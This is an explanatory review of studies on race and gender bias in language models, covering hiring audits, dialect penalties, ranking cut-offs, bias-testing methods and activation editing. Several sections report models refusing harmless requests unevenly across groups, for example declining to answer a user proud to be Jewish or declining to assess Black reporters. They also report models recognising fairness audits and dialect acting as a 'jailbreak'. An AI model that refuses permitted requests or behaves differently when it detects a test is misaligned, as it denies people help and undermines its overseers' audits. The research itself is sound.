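When recent models judge job applicants by name, they mostly favor women and Black candidates or show no gap. In the experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues, all 22 gender effects favored women and all 21 race or ethnicity effects favored minorities.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found the same change of direction across generations of models. They asked 14 models whether to give candidates a phone interview, adapting a field experiment in which researchers had sent fictitious applications to large US companies. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in having a typically Black or typically white name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted white candidates 2.1 percentage points more often, a slightly larger gap than the 1.6 points in the field experiment. Of the 13 models released later, nine favored Black candidates,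 by up to 3.0 points in Llama 3.1 8B, and four showed no significant gap.

The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 favored men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favored women, by up to 5.8 points in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

Other experiments found effects in the same direction. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese résumés. All five gave women higher scores than identically qualified men, and the difference was significant in four. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found that names typical of white men scored lowest wherever a hiring effect remained significant after statistical correction. But these effects were at most about a third as large as the random variation between repeated runs.

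These findings don't show that any particular product is free of discrimination. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Their experiment tested general-purpose models with a short prompt, and a commercial hiring system may behave differently.

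Tests based on dialect usually show an effect in the opposite direction. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues reported that language models described African Americans positively when a prompt named their race, but associated text in African American English with negative stereotypes. The gap was especially wide in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, compared the effects of names and dialect on the same 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts. The table shows the average change in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points.

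| Question | Black name instead of white name | African American English instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person hireable? | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Is this person self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |

All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable but writers of African American English as less hireable. The same names also made people seem less self-disciplined, so the models had not simply become more favorable to Black people.

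Naming the race or dialect doesn't reliably protect people either. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), telling models which dialect a text was in often increased their bias against its writer, contrary to the earlier pattern. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports dialect stereotypes in the probabilities that models assign to words such as "shady" and "aggressive", but does not test decisions.

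### Dialect compared with stated identity

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether models respond differently when users state their identity than when they reveal it through dialect. They had two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia. Some prompts began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others had no such statement, and their instruction was written in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

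Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to fail to complete the sentence for users who said they were Black than for users who said they were white. This difference almost disappeared when dialect signalled the user's race instead. Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect acts as a "jailbreak" that gets past safety training.

Their counts suggest a simpler explanation, which is that Gemma became more evasive when users stated an identity. It gave evasive replies to 630 requests from users who said they were Black. Without such a statement, it did so for only 116 requests in African American English and 95 in standard English. Safety training may also have had little to do with the evasiveness, since only 38 of the 1,743 failures were outright refusals. The rest were replies such as a request for the full prompt.

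Compared with answers to white users, answers were less negative about their subject when users said they were Black and more negative when users wrote in African American English, though both differences were under 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that a model can treat a stated identity and an implied one differently. The experiment adds little to the evidence on hiring, because it used only one wording for each dialect and did not ask the models to make decisions about anyone.

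### Why do the tests point in different directions?

Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected the bias that is easiest to notice. It is easy to compare the scores of résumés that are identical except for the names Emily and Lakisha, and researchers have done so for years. A penalty for dialect is harder to spot, so training may not have corrected it. Gao and colleagues also attribute the reversal to changes in alignment training. As evidence, they note that the models that favored Black candidates most also tended to favor women, as we would expect if both preferences had the same cause.

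If this is right, it counts against the simplest version of the argument about refusal training, because training that affected only statements would have left the preference for white names in place. Training seems to have changed the decisions themselves, at least in a format that resembles a well-known test. But the decisions still depend on race, and a rejected white applicant has the same complaint as a rejected Black applicant would have had in 2023. The evidence for overcorrection is also indirect, because Gao and colleagues had only one model from 2023 and did not compare any model before and after alignment training.

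Another explanation is that dialect changes the writing as well as the writer's apparent identity. In the loan experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues, the two Gemma models approved applications written formally 3.3 and 4.4 points more often than the same applications written casually. A model that penalizes informality could mark down African American English without representing the writer's race. Speakers of the dialect would be worse off either way. Törnberg's paired texts matched in content, so the penalty wasn't for saying less, but his hireability result rests on only 15 pairs.

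The tasks also differ. Bai and colleagues made models assign two people to two roles, one of which fitted a stereotype, so even a weak association could decide the outcome. In a hiring test, the model judges whether one person is good enough for one job. Even within hiring, the direction of bias can depend on the question. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that models from around 2023 were more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but most recommended paying women less. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single direction of bias in each model.

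### Rankings and cut-offs

Employers often use software to rank applicants, then read from the top. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes that the highest-ranked candidates get a disproportionate share of recruiters' attention. A small difference in scores can therefore have a large effect on who gets an interview.

Suppose two equally qualified groups of the same size would have scores that follow the same bell curve, but a model adds 0.1 standard deviations to one group's scores. The table shows the share of each group that an employer would select at different cut-offs.

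| Overall share selected | Favored group | Other group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 9.1% | 0.84 |
| 1% | 1.14% | 0.87% | 0.77 |

A common US test for adverse impact, the four-fifths rule, flags a ratio of selection rates below 0.8. The same bias would pass this test if the employer interviewed half of applicants but fail it if the employer interviewed one in a hundred. The bias harms only applicants close to the cut-off, and they make up a larger proportion of the people selected when the cut-off is stricter.

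Some of the strongest evidence that names affect rankings comes from embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers. Software can then rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of a job advert. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the names on top-ranked résumés with names that suggested a different race or gender. On average, 46% of the résumés in the top five dropped out of the top five.

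Much of this was instability rather than a preference for one group. Swapping a name for another from the same group, or adding ten typos, sometimes moved résumés about as much. The favored group also varied by model. In the top tenth of results, white men were most often the largest group with one company's model, and white women with another's. A large change in ranking therefore isn't good evidence that the model was acting on race or gender, though the difference between instability and preference may not matter much to an applicant who loses an interview over a name. These results also provide little evidence about the effects of refusal training, because embedding models don't hold conversations.

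*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reanalyzes an earlier résumé-ranking experiment by Wilson and Caliskan. When one embedding model, GritLM, selected the top 50 candidates, the least selected group was chosen at an average of 76% of the rate of the most selected group, below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule. Most of the outcomes would pass a looser 67% threshold based on statistical significance. Comparing the extremes of several groups also exaggerates the gap, since some group will come last by chance.

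Chat models that rank candidates directly show much smaller effects. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models judge charity requests that differed in the requester's name and circumstances. The models slightly favored minorities when they rated requests one at a time, but ranked some minority groups slightly lower when they compared requests side by side. When the models divided $10,000 among requests, racial differences averaged $36 if only the names differed and $121 if the requests also varied in other ways. Race and gender mattered far less than whether people seemed responsible for their own hardship.

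*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether this reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. The study sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants at a time. The 36 planned comparisons were between white applicants and Black, Hispanic or Asian applicants, or between men and women. None showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

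This null result is informative for hiring because the researchers calculated how large an effect they could have missed. With extra data, they could rule out an average penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 places in a ranking of four, or about one place every 19 rankings. They could not rule out effects of 0.13 places in lending or 0.23 in triage. Being listed first in the prompt improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, or about 0.09 standard deviations, and no demographic effect was larger. An employer using one of these models might do more for fairness by shuffling the order of applicants than by hiding their names.

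Two other experiments found little or no effect. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) used Indian names that signal caste and gender. Given a clear job description, the models showed little or no bias on average, and the significant differences were concentrated in one model, Nemotron. *Beyond the Name* (2026) removed direct identifiers from résumés and found that models could still infer applicants' ethnic background from the remaining text. However, the models did not detectably use it in their suitability scores, where any common effect was below 0.13 points out of 100.

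### What can a counterfactual audit show?

Most of these experiments are counterfactual audits, which are tests that use counterfactual pairs. They are better at showing that a cue affected a decision than at showing which attribute was responsible.

A name can signal social class and how familiar a person seems, as well as race. Morla and colleagues found that the names they tested signaled race almost perfectly, but impressions of social class followed the same pattern. A preference for one set of names could therefore be a preference for wealthier applicants. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) makes the related point that if a model links a surname to an elite university, this is evidence that it associates the name with status, but doesn't show that it would treat the person differently.

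Stating the attribute avoids this problem but creates another. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) inserted racial labels into fixed sentences, such as "A {race} cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons", and had models classify the tone. The models mistook positive or neutral sentences for negative ones unusually often when the label was "White". The researchers attribute this to writers usually mentioning race only when a person isn't white, which makes "White cartoonist" an unusual phrase in the text that models learn from. Unusual wording might also have contributed to the case of the Caucasian janitor, but it can't explain the preference for minorities in tests that changed only the name.

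An audit's rules can also produce or reverse a result. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), models choosing between equally qualified software engineers selected white applicants more often than Black applicants when the models could decline to choose, but not when they had to pick one. A yes-or-no question can hide an effect if the answer is yes for nearly everyone, as it was for most models in *Beyond the Name*.

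Chance differences can also look like bias. Morla and colleagues first compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the gap between two repeated runs, and took a ratio of about 2.4 as a sign of substantial bias. They then proved that the ratio would average about 2.25 even if the model treated all six groups identically, because the extremes of six random numbers tend to be further apart than two random numbers. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a different mistake. Rewording their prompt appeared to reverse the racial gap, until they noticed that the Black and white names in that comparison were attached to different applications.

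Models also recognize many audits. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models ranking requests they had answered earlier and asked what the requests were for. When the applications were identical, the models described 89% of the requests as tests of fairness or bias. They had given every applicant in those requests the same rank, but they also did this when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so a tie might simply be the right answer for otherwise identical applicants. When the applicants varied in quality, models called the request a fairness test only 2% of the time, and the researchers still found no significant racial gap.

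Finally, a null result applies only to the cues the audit tested. Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 often failed to infer race from a name, so a model may treat Black and white names alike because it hasn't inferred anyone's race. An applicant's cover letter, dialect and work history could together reveal much more than a name. The evidence that recent models rank people fairly comes mostly from changing the name on otherwise identical applications. Törnberg's results suggest that a model can pass that test and still penalize the same group when the cue is the way they write.

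## Can blocking statements make bias worse, or hide it from tests?

Some researchers argue that training a model not to state a belief can do damage, not just fail to change its decisions. A model trained to avoid the subject of race might fail to notice when race is relevant. A model can also treat people unequally through its refusals, and tests that ignore refusals can miss this.

### Reading "black" as a color

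In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training, using 9,232 prompts based on psychological tests of racial stereotypes. An indirect prompt gave the model two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and asked it to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. A matching direct prompt asked how much it agreed with a statement linking each color word to one of the objects. Other prompts contrasted pleasant words with unpleasant ones, or words for innocence with words for guilt.

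| | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the stereotype when asked directly | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model would score about 0% on the direct questions and 50% on the pairings. Bai and colleagues had already found that models can pass direct tests of bias and fail indirect ones. These results suggest that alignment can widen that gap.

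Sun and colleagues propose that an aligned model has safeguards against racial stereotypes that engage only when the model represents race. In a bare list of words, "black" could mean a race or a color. If the aligned model reads it as a color, the safeguards don't engage.

They tested this on the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took the activations for "black" and "white" from the word lists and copied them into a new prompt, which asked whether a placeholder word referred to race or color. The aligned model's activations shifted the answer toward "color" by almost the same amount as when the original prompt had told the model to treat the words purely as colors. Activations from the model before alignment favored neither answer by much. When the lists used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model's activations shifted the answer strongly toward "race".

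The researchers then restored the racial reading by recording the activations for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and substituting them into the word lists. Stereotyped pairings in the aligned 8B model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The substitution worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. Further training on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms reduced the figure to 42.4%. Adding a racial concept helped, which is surprising because most attempts to reduce bias try to remove such concepts from a model.

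### Is an association with a color a racial bias?

A model that pairs "black" with "grenade" may not be associating anything with Black people. The word is negative in many English phrases, such as "black mark", and many weapons are black.

The controls in the same study support this objection. The aligned 70B model made the stereotyped pairing 93.6% of the time when the prompt told it to treat the words as colors, about as often as without that instruction. When names replaced "black" and "white", it made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time. A neutral model would do so 50% of the time, so the aligned model leaned against the stereotype when race was clear. The rise to 91.4% is therefore poor evidence that alignment made the model more prejudiced against Black people.

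Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, regardless of its cause. This standard is reasonable for text that people will read, but less useful for predicting how a model will treat a job applicant, whose name or biography often makes the racial meaning clear.

The experiment that restored the racial reading is ambiguous for the same reason. Changing "black" from a color to a race changes the question, so a different answer doesn't show that the model had been acting on a belief about race. Some of the 431 training examples also went beyond defining the words and described unequal treatment at work, which may have taught the model to bring up discrimination. And the researchers studied the mechanism in the aligned 8B model, whose safeguards often failed even on direct questions. It gave biased answers to 61.1% of them, compared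 with 8.1% for the 70B model.

A narrower version of their hypothesis is still plausible. A safeguard that depends on the model representing race will not activate when the cue is too subtle or ambiguous. This would help explain why the models Törnberg tested rated people with Black names as more hireable but penalized African American English.

### Other comparisons before and after training

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, found that three kinds of training on human preferences barely changed the overall pattern of a model's hidden associations. They trained Llama 3 8B, mostly on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, then measured how strongly it associated traits such as "brilliant" with the writers of tweets in African American English and standard English. Associations with explicit racial labels changed more. These training runs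 were much smaller than a commercial developer's, so the results don't rule out the effect Sun and colleagues describe, but they show that training doesn't always cause it.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten pairs of models before and after alignment. The models judged candidates for 177 occupations from profiles that stated each candidate's qualifications, gender, race and any disability. The table converts the reported effects into differences in how often the models selected otherwise identical candidates.

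| Comparison | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 3% more often | 13% more often |
| Black compared with white candidates | 2% more often | 10% more often |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled candidates | 3% less often | 8% less often |

These results support Gao and colleagues' suggestion that alignment explains why recent models favor women and Black candidates. They also show that the same training can increase a bias against another group. One possible reason is that the training data covers some groups less. In the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, whose training data is fully public, content advocating equality was 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race.

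However, alignment also made the models respond much more strongly to everything else in the profiles. Before alignment, they hardly responded to qualifications. Afterwards, the weights on qualifications were 235% to 352% higher, while the disability penalty was 152% higher. So a disability counted for less after alignment relative to qualifications such as an extra year of education. The absolute penalty was still larger than before alignment, but much smaller than in field experiments, where human employers gave disabled candidates 41% fewer positive responses.

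The same problem affects the comparison by Sun and colleagues. A model that has not learned to follow instructions may answer partly at random, which pulls its scores toward 50%. Some of the rise from 64.1% to 91.4% could reflect more consistent answers rather than a stronger association. Alignment training also teaches much more than refusing, so none of these studies isolates the effect of teaching a model not to say something.

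### Refusals that discard information

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, tested whether a model's trust in a person's report depends on how the prompt describes that person. Two chips come from the same urn, and the model must judge whether that urn is mostly red or mostly blue. It is given the color of one chip, and another participant reports the color of the other. The report is true 80% of the time, but the prompt doesn't give this figure. The model first states the reporter's reliability as a number from 0 to 1, then works out which kind of urn is more likely.

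Suppose 70% of the chips in the red urn are red, 30% of those in the blue urn are red, and the two urns are equally likely. If a reporter who is right 80% of the time says "red", the probability of the red urn should rise from 50% to

(0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 62%

If the model sets the reliability at 0.5, it treats the report as a coin toss, so the probability stays at 50%. Arnold and colleagues count an answer of exactly 0.5 as declining to assess the reporter. Declining seems to be a separate choice rather than an extreme form of distrust, because almost no answers fell between 0.5 and 0.6.

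They ran 6,600 sessions on OpenAI and Anthropic models, some at more than one level of reasoning effort. Only the description of the reporter varied systematically. The table shows five of the ten configurations.

| Model and reasoning effort | Declined, Black reporter | Declined, white reporter | Trust if assessed, Black | Trust if assessed, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
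| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, default | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The gap was widest in Luna, which trusted Black reporters slightly more whenever it assessed them. An audit that excluded the other sessions would conclude that it favored them. But each time it declined, the reporter's reliability dropped to 0.5. Averaged over all sessions, Luna's trust was

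- 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.69 for Black reporters
- 0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.78 for white reporters

Luna is not typical, though. Opus 5 never declined, Terra declined white reporters more often, and the gap in Sonnet 5 was not statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 refused many prompts before producing an answer, including 66% of those with a Black reporter and 41% of those with a white one.

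A reliability of 0.5 is defensible for a stranger with no track record, but giving that answer five times as often when the stranger is Black is much harder to defend. Arnold and colleagues attribute the pattern to alignment, though they did not test any model before alignment. Their explanation fits the models' written reasons, which often mention a protected identity or include a statement of impartiality. But those reasons did not reliably predict the numbers, because models gave the same reason for answers from 0.5 to 1.

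The models' reasons also seemed to depend on particular words in the prompt. Luna's reasons for declining mentioned the reporter's identity in 65% of cases when the prompt said "Black". In Spanish, they mentioned it in 70% of cases for "afrodescendiente" but never for "negro".

Simple instructions made the results worse. After a warning that reports are not always accurate, Luna at low effort declined 72% of Black reporters, up from 34%, and 37% of white reporters, up from 13%. When told to treat the description as irrelevant, it declined most reporters in every group.

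Feedback was more effective. In a twelve-round version, a program scored the model's stated reliability and revealed after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between Black and white reporters was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations. Employers and lenders rarely get feedback this good, because they don't find out how the people they turned down would have performed.

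### Refusals that depend on the group

Models also refuse harmless requests about some groups more often than others. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. An older version, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory.

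Image models can show similar gaps. *VISTA* (2026) reports how often six models refused to answer questions about people of different ethnic groups. Qwen2-VL refused in 51% of cases for Asian people and 35% for Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused in 65% for Asian people and 49% for Middle Eastern people. The other four models almost never refused.

A group is worse off when a model refuses fewer of the harmful requests that target it. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, sent 32,800 requests for hostile text to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, changing only the targeted group. On average, the models refused most often when the target was Mexican, Jewish or transgender people, and least often for Americans, Canadians, French people, men, women and Taoists. A model that refuses to write stereotypes about Mexicans should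 also refuse to write them about the French, though some extra caution about groups that often face abuse may be reasonable.

Groups that often face abuse do not always get this protection either. Al Hasan and Biswas found that models were often worse at blocking attacks on disabled people than attacks on racial and religious groups. Airavata, an Indian model, had the worst result, producing harmful text for 9% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities.

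Refusals can also block the negative half of a stereotype more often than the positive half. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, models filled in blanks by matching groups to descriptions. They refused 8.7% of prompts with negative descriptions related to caste, such as "polluted", but 1.0% of those with positive ones, such as "pure". For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. A model that refuses to say which caste is "polluted" but says which is "pure" still conveys much of the stereotype.

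### How refusals distort tests

Bias is harder to measure when a model refuses questions about one group more often than another. Suppose a model gets 100 questions about each of two groups, and refuses 40 about group A and 10 about group B. For each group, 20% of the answers it does give are biased against that group.

| Treatment of refusals | Bias rate for group A | Bias rate for group B |
|---|---|---|
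| Exclude them | 20% | 20% |
| Count them as unbiased | 12% | 18% |

Excluding refusals hides that people asking about group A get far fewer answers. Counting refusals as unbiased makes group A look better treated. The true bias rate could also be higher than 20% if the refused questions were most likely to produce biased answers.

In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a small experiment. They asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions, in situations such as renting a room or allocating housing assistance. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused. When asked how it would feel about a social situation, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When asked what action to take, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans.

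The researchers then applied seven automated tools for detecting bias, including word lists and language models acting as judges. With refusals excluded, the Llama-based judge flagged answers to the social questions as biased 2.38 times as often for North Koreans as for Americans. Including refusals made the bias look smaller, reducing the ratio to 2.03, because the model refused more often when asked about North Koreans and the judge usually rated refusals as unbiased.

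One tool seemed to detect the unequal refusals, but only by accident. HurtLex, a list of offensive words in many categories, gave North Koreans a worse score when the researchers included refusals because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the list.

Kashif and colleagues argue that better judges would not solve the problem, because each tool scores one response at a time. Unequal refusals show up only when someone compares many responses. Those refusals also have to be counted carefully. In the prompts about actions, the original filter failed to recognize 20 refusals that used a curly apostrophe, and leaving them out would have reduced the apparent gap in refusals from 1.76 times to 1.15 times.

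The experiment can't show how common the problem is, since only one small model refused. The model may also have associated North Korea with sanctions, which would be a different reason for caution. But the arithmetic applies to any test that excludes refusals or counts them as unbiased.

Kashif and colleagues recommend publishing each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the answers. *Position* (2026) proposes something similar, with an example rule that flags a gap of more than 10 percentage points. Tests can also use tasks that models don't refuse. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave models photographs of users, had them write stories and answer exam questions for those users, and got no refusals. Such tasks reveal more about bias in the answers but can't detect unequal refusals. Both kinds of test are useful because *Silenced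 Biases* (2025) found that preferences between groups can persist even when a model refuses to answer.

### Comparing generations of models

In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) argue that safety training has changed the form of discrimination more than its extent. They collected 450,000 completions of phrases such as "Women can" and "Why are men so" from 15 GPT models. GPT-5 counts as two of the 15 because they ran it both with and without an instruction to complete sentences.

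Explicit abuse disappeared in later models. Software that grouped the completions by topic found 15 clusters centered on rape, nearly all from GPT-2 and early GPT-3 models and mostly in response to prompts about women. It found none in GPT-4 or GPT-5.

Completions about men and women still differed in topic. GPT-2's completions about women contained 91 topics for every 100 in its completions about men, while GPT-4's contained 58. Without the instruction, GPT-5 mentioned breast cancer in 701 of 10,000 responses to prompts about men and in none of the 10,000 about women. It also refused 11.5% of the prompts about women and 0.6% of those about men. Standard classifiers rated the breast cancer responses as harmless, and the researchers conclude that such tools miss this kind of discrimination.

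The breast cancer result has a more innocent explanation. "Men can get breast cancer" is a natural thing to write because many people don't know it, while few need to be told that women can. GPT-5 is also a chat model, and "Men can" isn't a complete request. In one response, it listed questions the user might have meant to ask, including whether men can get breast cancer. This suggests part of the difference comes from the prompt format. Several differences between the genders shrank sharply when GPT-5 was told to complete sentences.

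Human ratings also suggest a real improvement. Wyer and colleagues had people check completions that one classifier had flagged as sexist and another had scored as non-toxic. The raters judged 77% of those from GPT-2 and 69% of those from GPT-3 to be demeaning or stereotyping, but none from GPT-4 and 8% from GPT-5 without the instruction. They flagged none of the breast cancer responses they checked. Wyer and colleagues accept that each of these responses is harmless on its own, but they see harm in how the responses differ between genders.

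Comparing model generations can't isolate the effect of safety training, because almost everything else changed too. Later models were larger, learned from different text and had external filters. GPT-2 continues a text, while GPT-5 replies to a message. Wyer and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and say they found a pattern rather than the effect of any one kind of training.

Their closest thing to a controlled comparison suggests that training on human preferences can help. Two versions of GPT-3, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, differed mainly in that the later one had this training. The gap between how negatively it portrayed women and men was 77% smaller than in the earlier version. But this is only one pair of models, and the same measure showed larger gaps in GPT-4 and GPT-5.

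### What blocking prevents

Even if blocking a statement doesn't change any decision, it can prevent harm the statement itself would cause. A woman who asks an assistant a question and receives a rape threat is harmed, whatever the model would have done with her CV. GPT-2 produced such text in response to ordinary phrases, and the disappearance of that text is a substantial benefit.

A model can avoid producing harmful text without refusing many harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models and found almost no correlation between how well a model avoided harmful text and how often it refused harmless requests. The table shows results for three of the models.

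| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that produced unsafe text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Blocking also protects privacy. Someone could ask a model to work out a colleague's religion or sexual orientation from their posts, much as Staab and colleagues had models infer details about Reddit users. If the model refuses, the colleague keeps some privacy, even if the model has formed a belief about them and would use it when recommending films.

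Finally, blocking stops models from stating false guesses as facts, like the baseless ones in Panda and colleagues' tests. Users can correct a wrong guess about themselves, but an employer may believe one about an applicant.

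## What can be changed inside the model instead?

Researchers who can access a model's activations can directly edit its representation of an attribute such as race or gender. They find a direction in the activations that represents the attribute, then change the activations along it while the model reads, for example, a résumé. The résumé and the model's weights stay the same. This might change the model's decisions, regardless of what it has learned to say about the attribute.

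### Finding a direction from averages

The most common method for finding a direction uses only averages. Researchers run a model on two sets of texts that differ in the attribute, such as job applications with typically Black and typically white names. They record the activations at one layer, average them within each set, and subtract one average from the other to get the direction. Anything unrelated to the attribute, such as work experience, should be about the same in both averages and cancel out.

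Suppose each activation had only two numbers instead of thousands, and the averages were (3, 5) for group A and (0, 1) for group B. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by the length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

To find how far along this direction an activation lies, multiply its first number by 0.6 and its second by 0.8, then add the results:

- Average of group A: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8
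- Average of group B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- Midpoint between the groups: (5.8 + 0.8) / 2 = 3.3

An applicant whose activation is (2, 4) lies at 4.4, which is closer to the average for group A.

### Three ways to edit an activation

The simplest edit, steering, adds a multiple of the direction. Subtracting five units moves this applicant by the whole distance between the two averages, from group A toward group B. A second edit projects the direction out, which means subtracting everything that lies along it, so that the applicant's position becomes zero. A third, affine concept editing, moves the activation only as far as the midpoint. The applicant lies 4.4 − 3.3 = 1.1 units beyond the midpoint, so the new activation is

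(2, 4) − 1.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.34, 3.12)

| Edit | New activation | Position along the direction | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 4) | 4.4 | 0 |
| Subtract five units | (−1, 0) | −0.6 | 5 |
| Project out | (−0.64, 0.48) | 0 | 4.4 |
| Move to the midpoint | (1.34, 3.12) | 3.3 | 1.1 |

These edits don't change what the activation encodes at right angles to the direction, which might include the applicant's experience. Projecting out and moving to the midpoint both give every applicant the same position along the direction, so they remove the same information. But projecting out puts everyone at zero, which in this example is below both groups' averages, and later layers may handle such unusual activations badly. The midpoint is closer to the values the model normally computes.

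Steering a model by adding a vector doesn't remove the information. If researchers shift each group by the full difference toward the other, the two averages trade places, and a new probe can tell the groups apart as easily as before. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) shows this for gender in Llama-2-7B. Adding a vector made the model favor words for the other gender in 92.6% of cases, but new probes could then identify the original gender 99.3% of the time, up from 78.1% before the edit. A more complicated nonlinear edit changed the preferred words in 99.2% of cases and reduced the probes' accuracy to 63.3%. It also removed some information about people's professions, lowering probe accuracy for profession from 56.2% to 49.5%.

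Steering is still useful for testing whether a direction can affect a decision. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. The model approved about 27% of each group. The researchers then pushed the activations for 32 approved applications with white names toward the average for Black names. At some middle layers, a push 40 times as large as the average difference turned almost all the approvals into rejections.

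An applicant's name would not normally move the activations nearly that far, so the result doesn't show that race affects the model's ordinary decisions. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann computed directions from two sets of names of the same race, and these flipped far fewer decisions. But those directions were also much shorter, so multiplying them by the same number gave a weaker push. Pushes in the opposite direction give better evidence. They were as large as the original pushes but had little effect, so the rejections probably weren't just a result of disrupting the model. In Qwen2.5 14B, decisions about applicants with Black names were easier to flip.

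The choice of layers also matters. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that steering against dialect bias worked best when applied to four layers that earlier tests had shown to affect the output. It worked less well on the most important layer alone, the four middle layers or four random layers.

### From repeated projection to LEACE

Early methods for removing gender from word representations relied on directions that people chose by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced this with a procedure that learns the directions from data, called iterative nullspace projection:

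1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute.
2. Project out the direction that the classifier relies on.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying whether words had male or female associations fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network was still right 85% of the time. Each round also deletes a dimension that may contain other useful information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the group averages protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds, and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

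*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that a linear classifier can't learn to predict an attribute if and only if every group has the same average activation.

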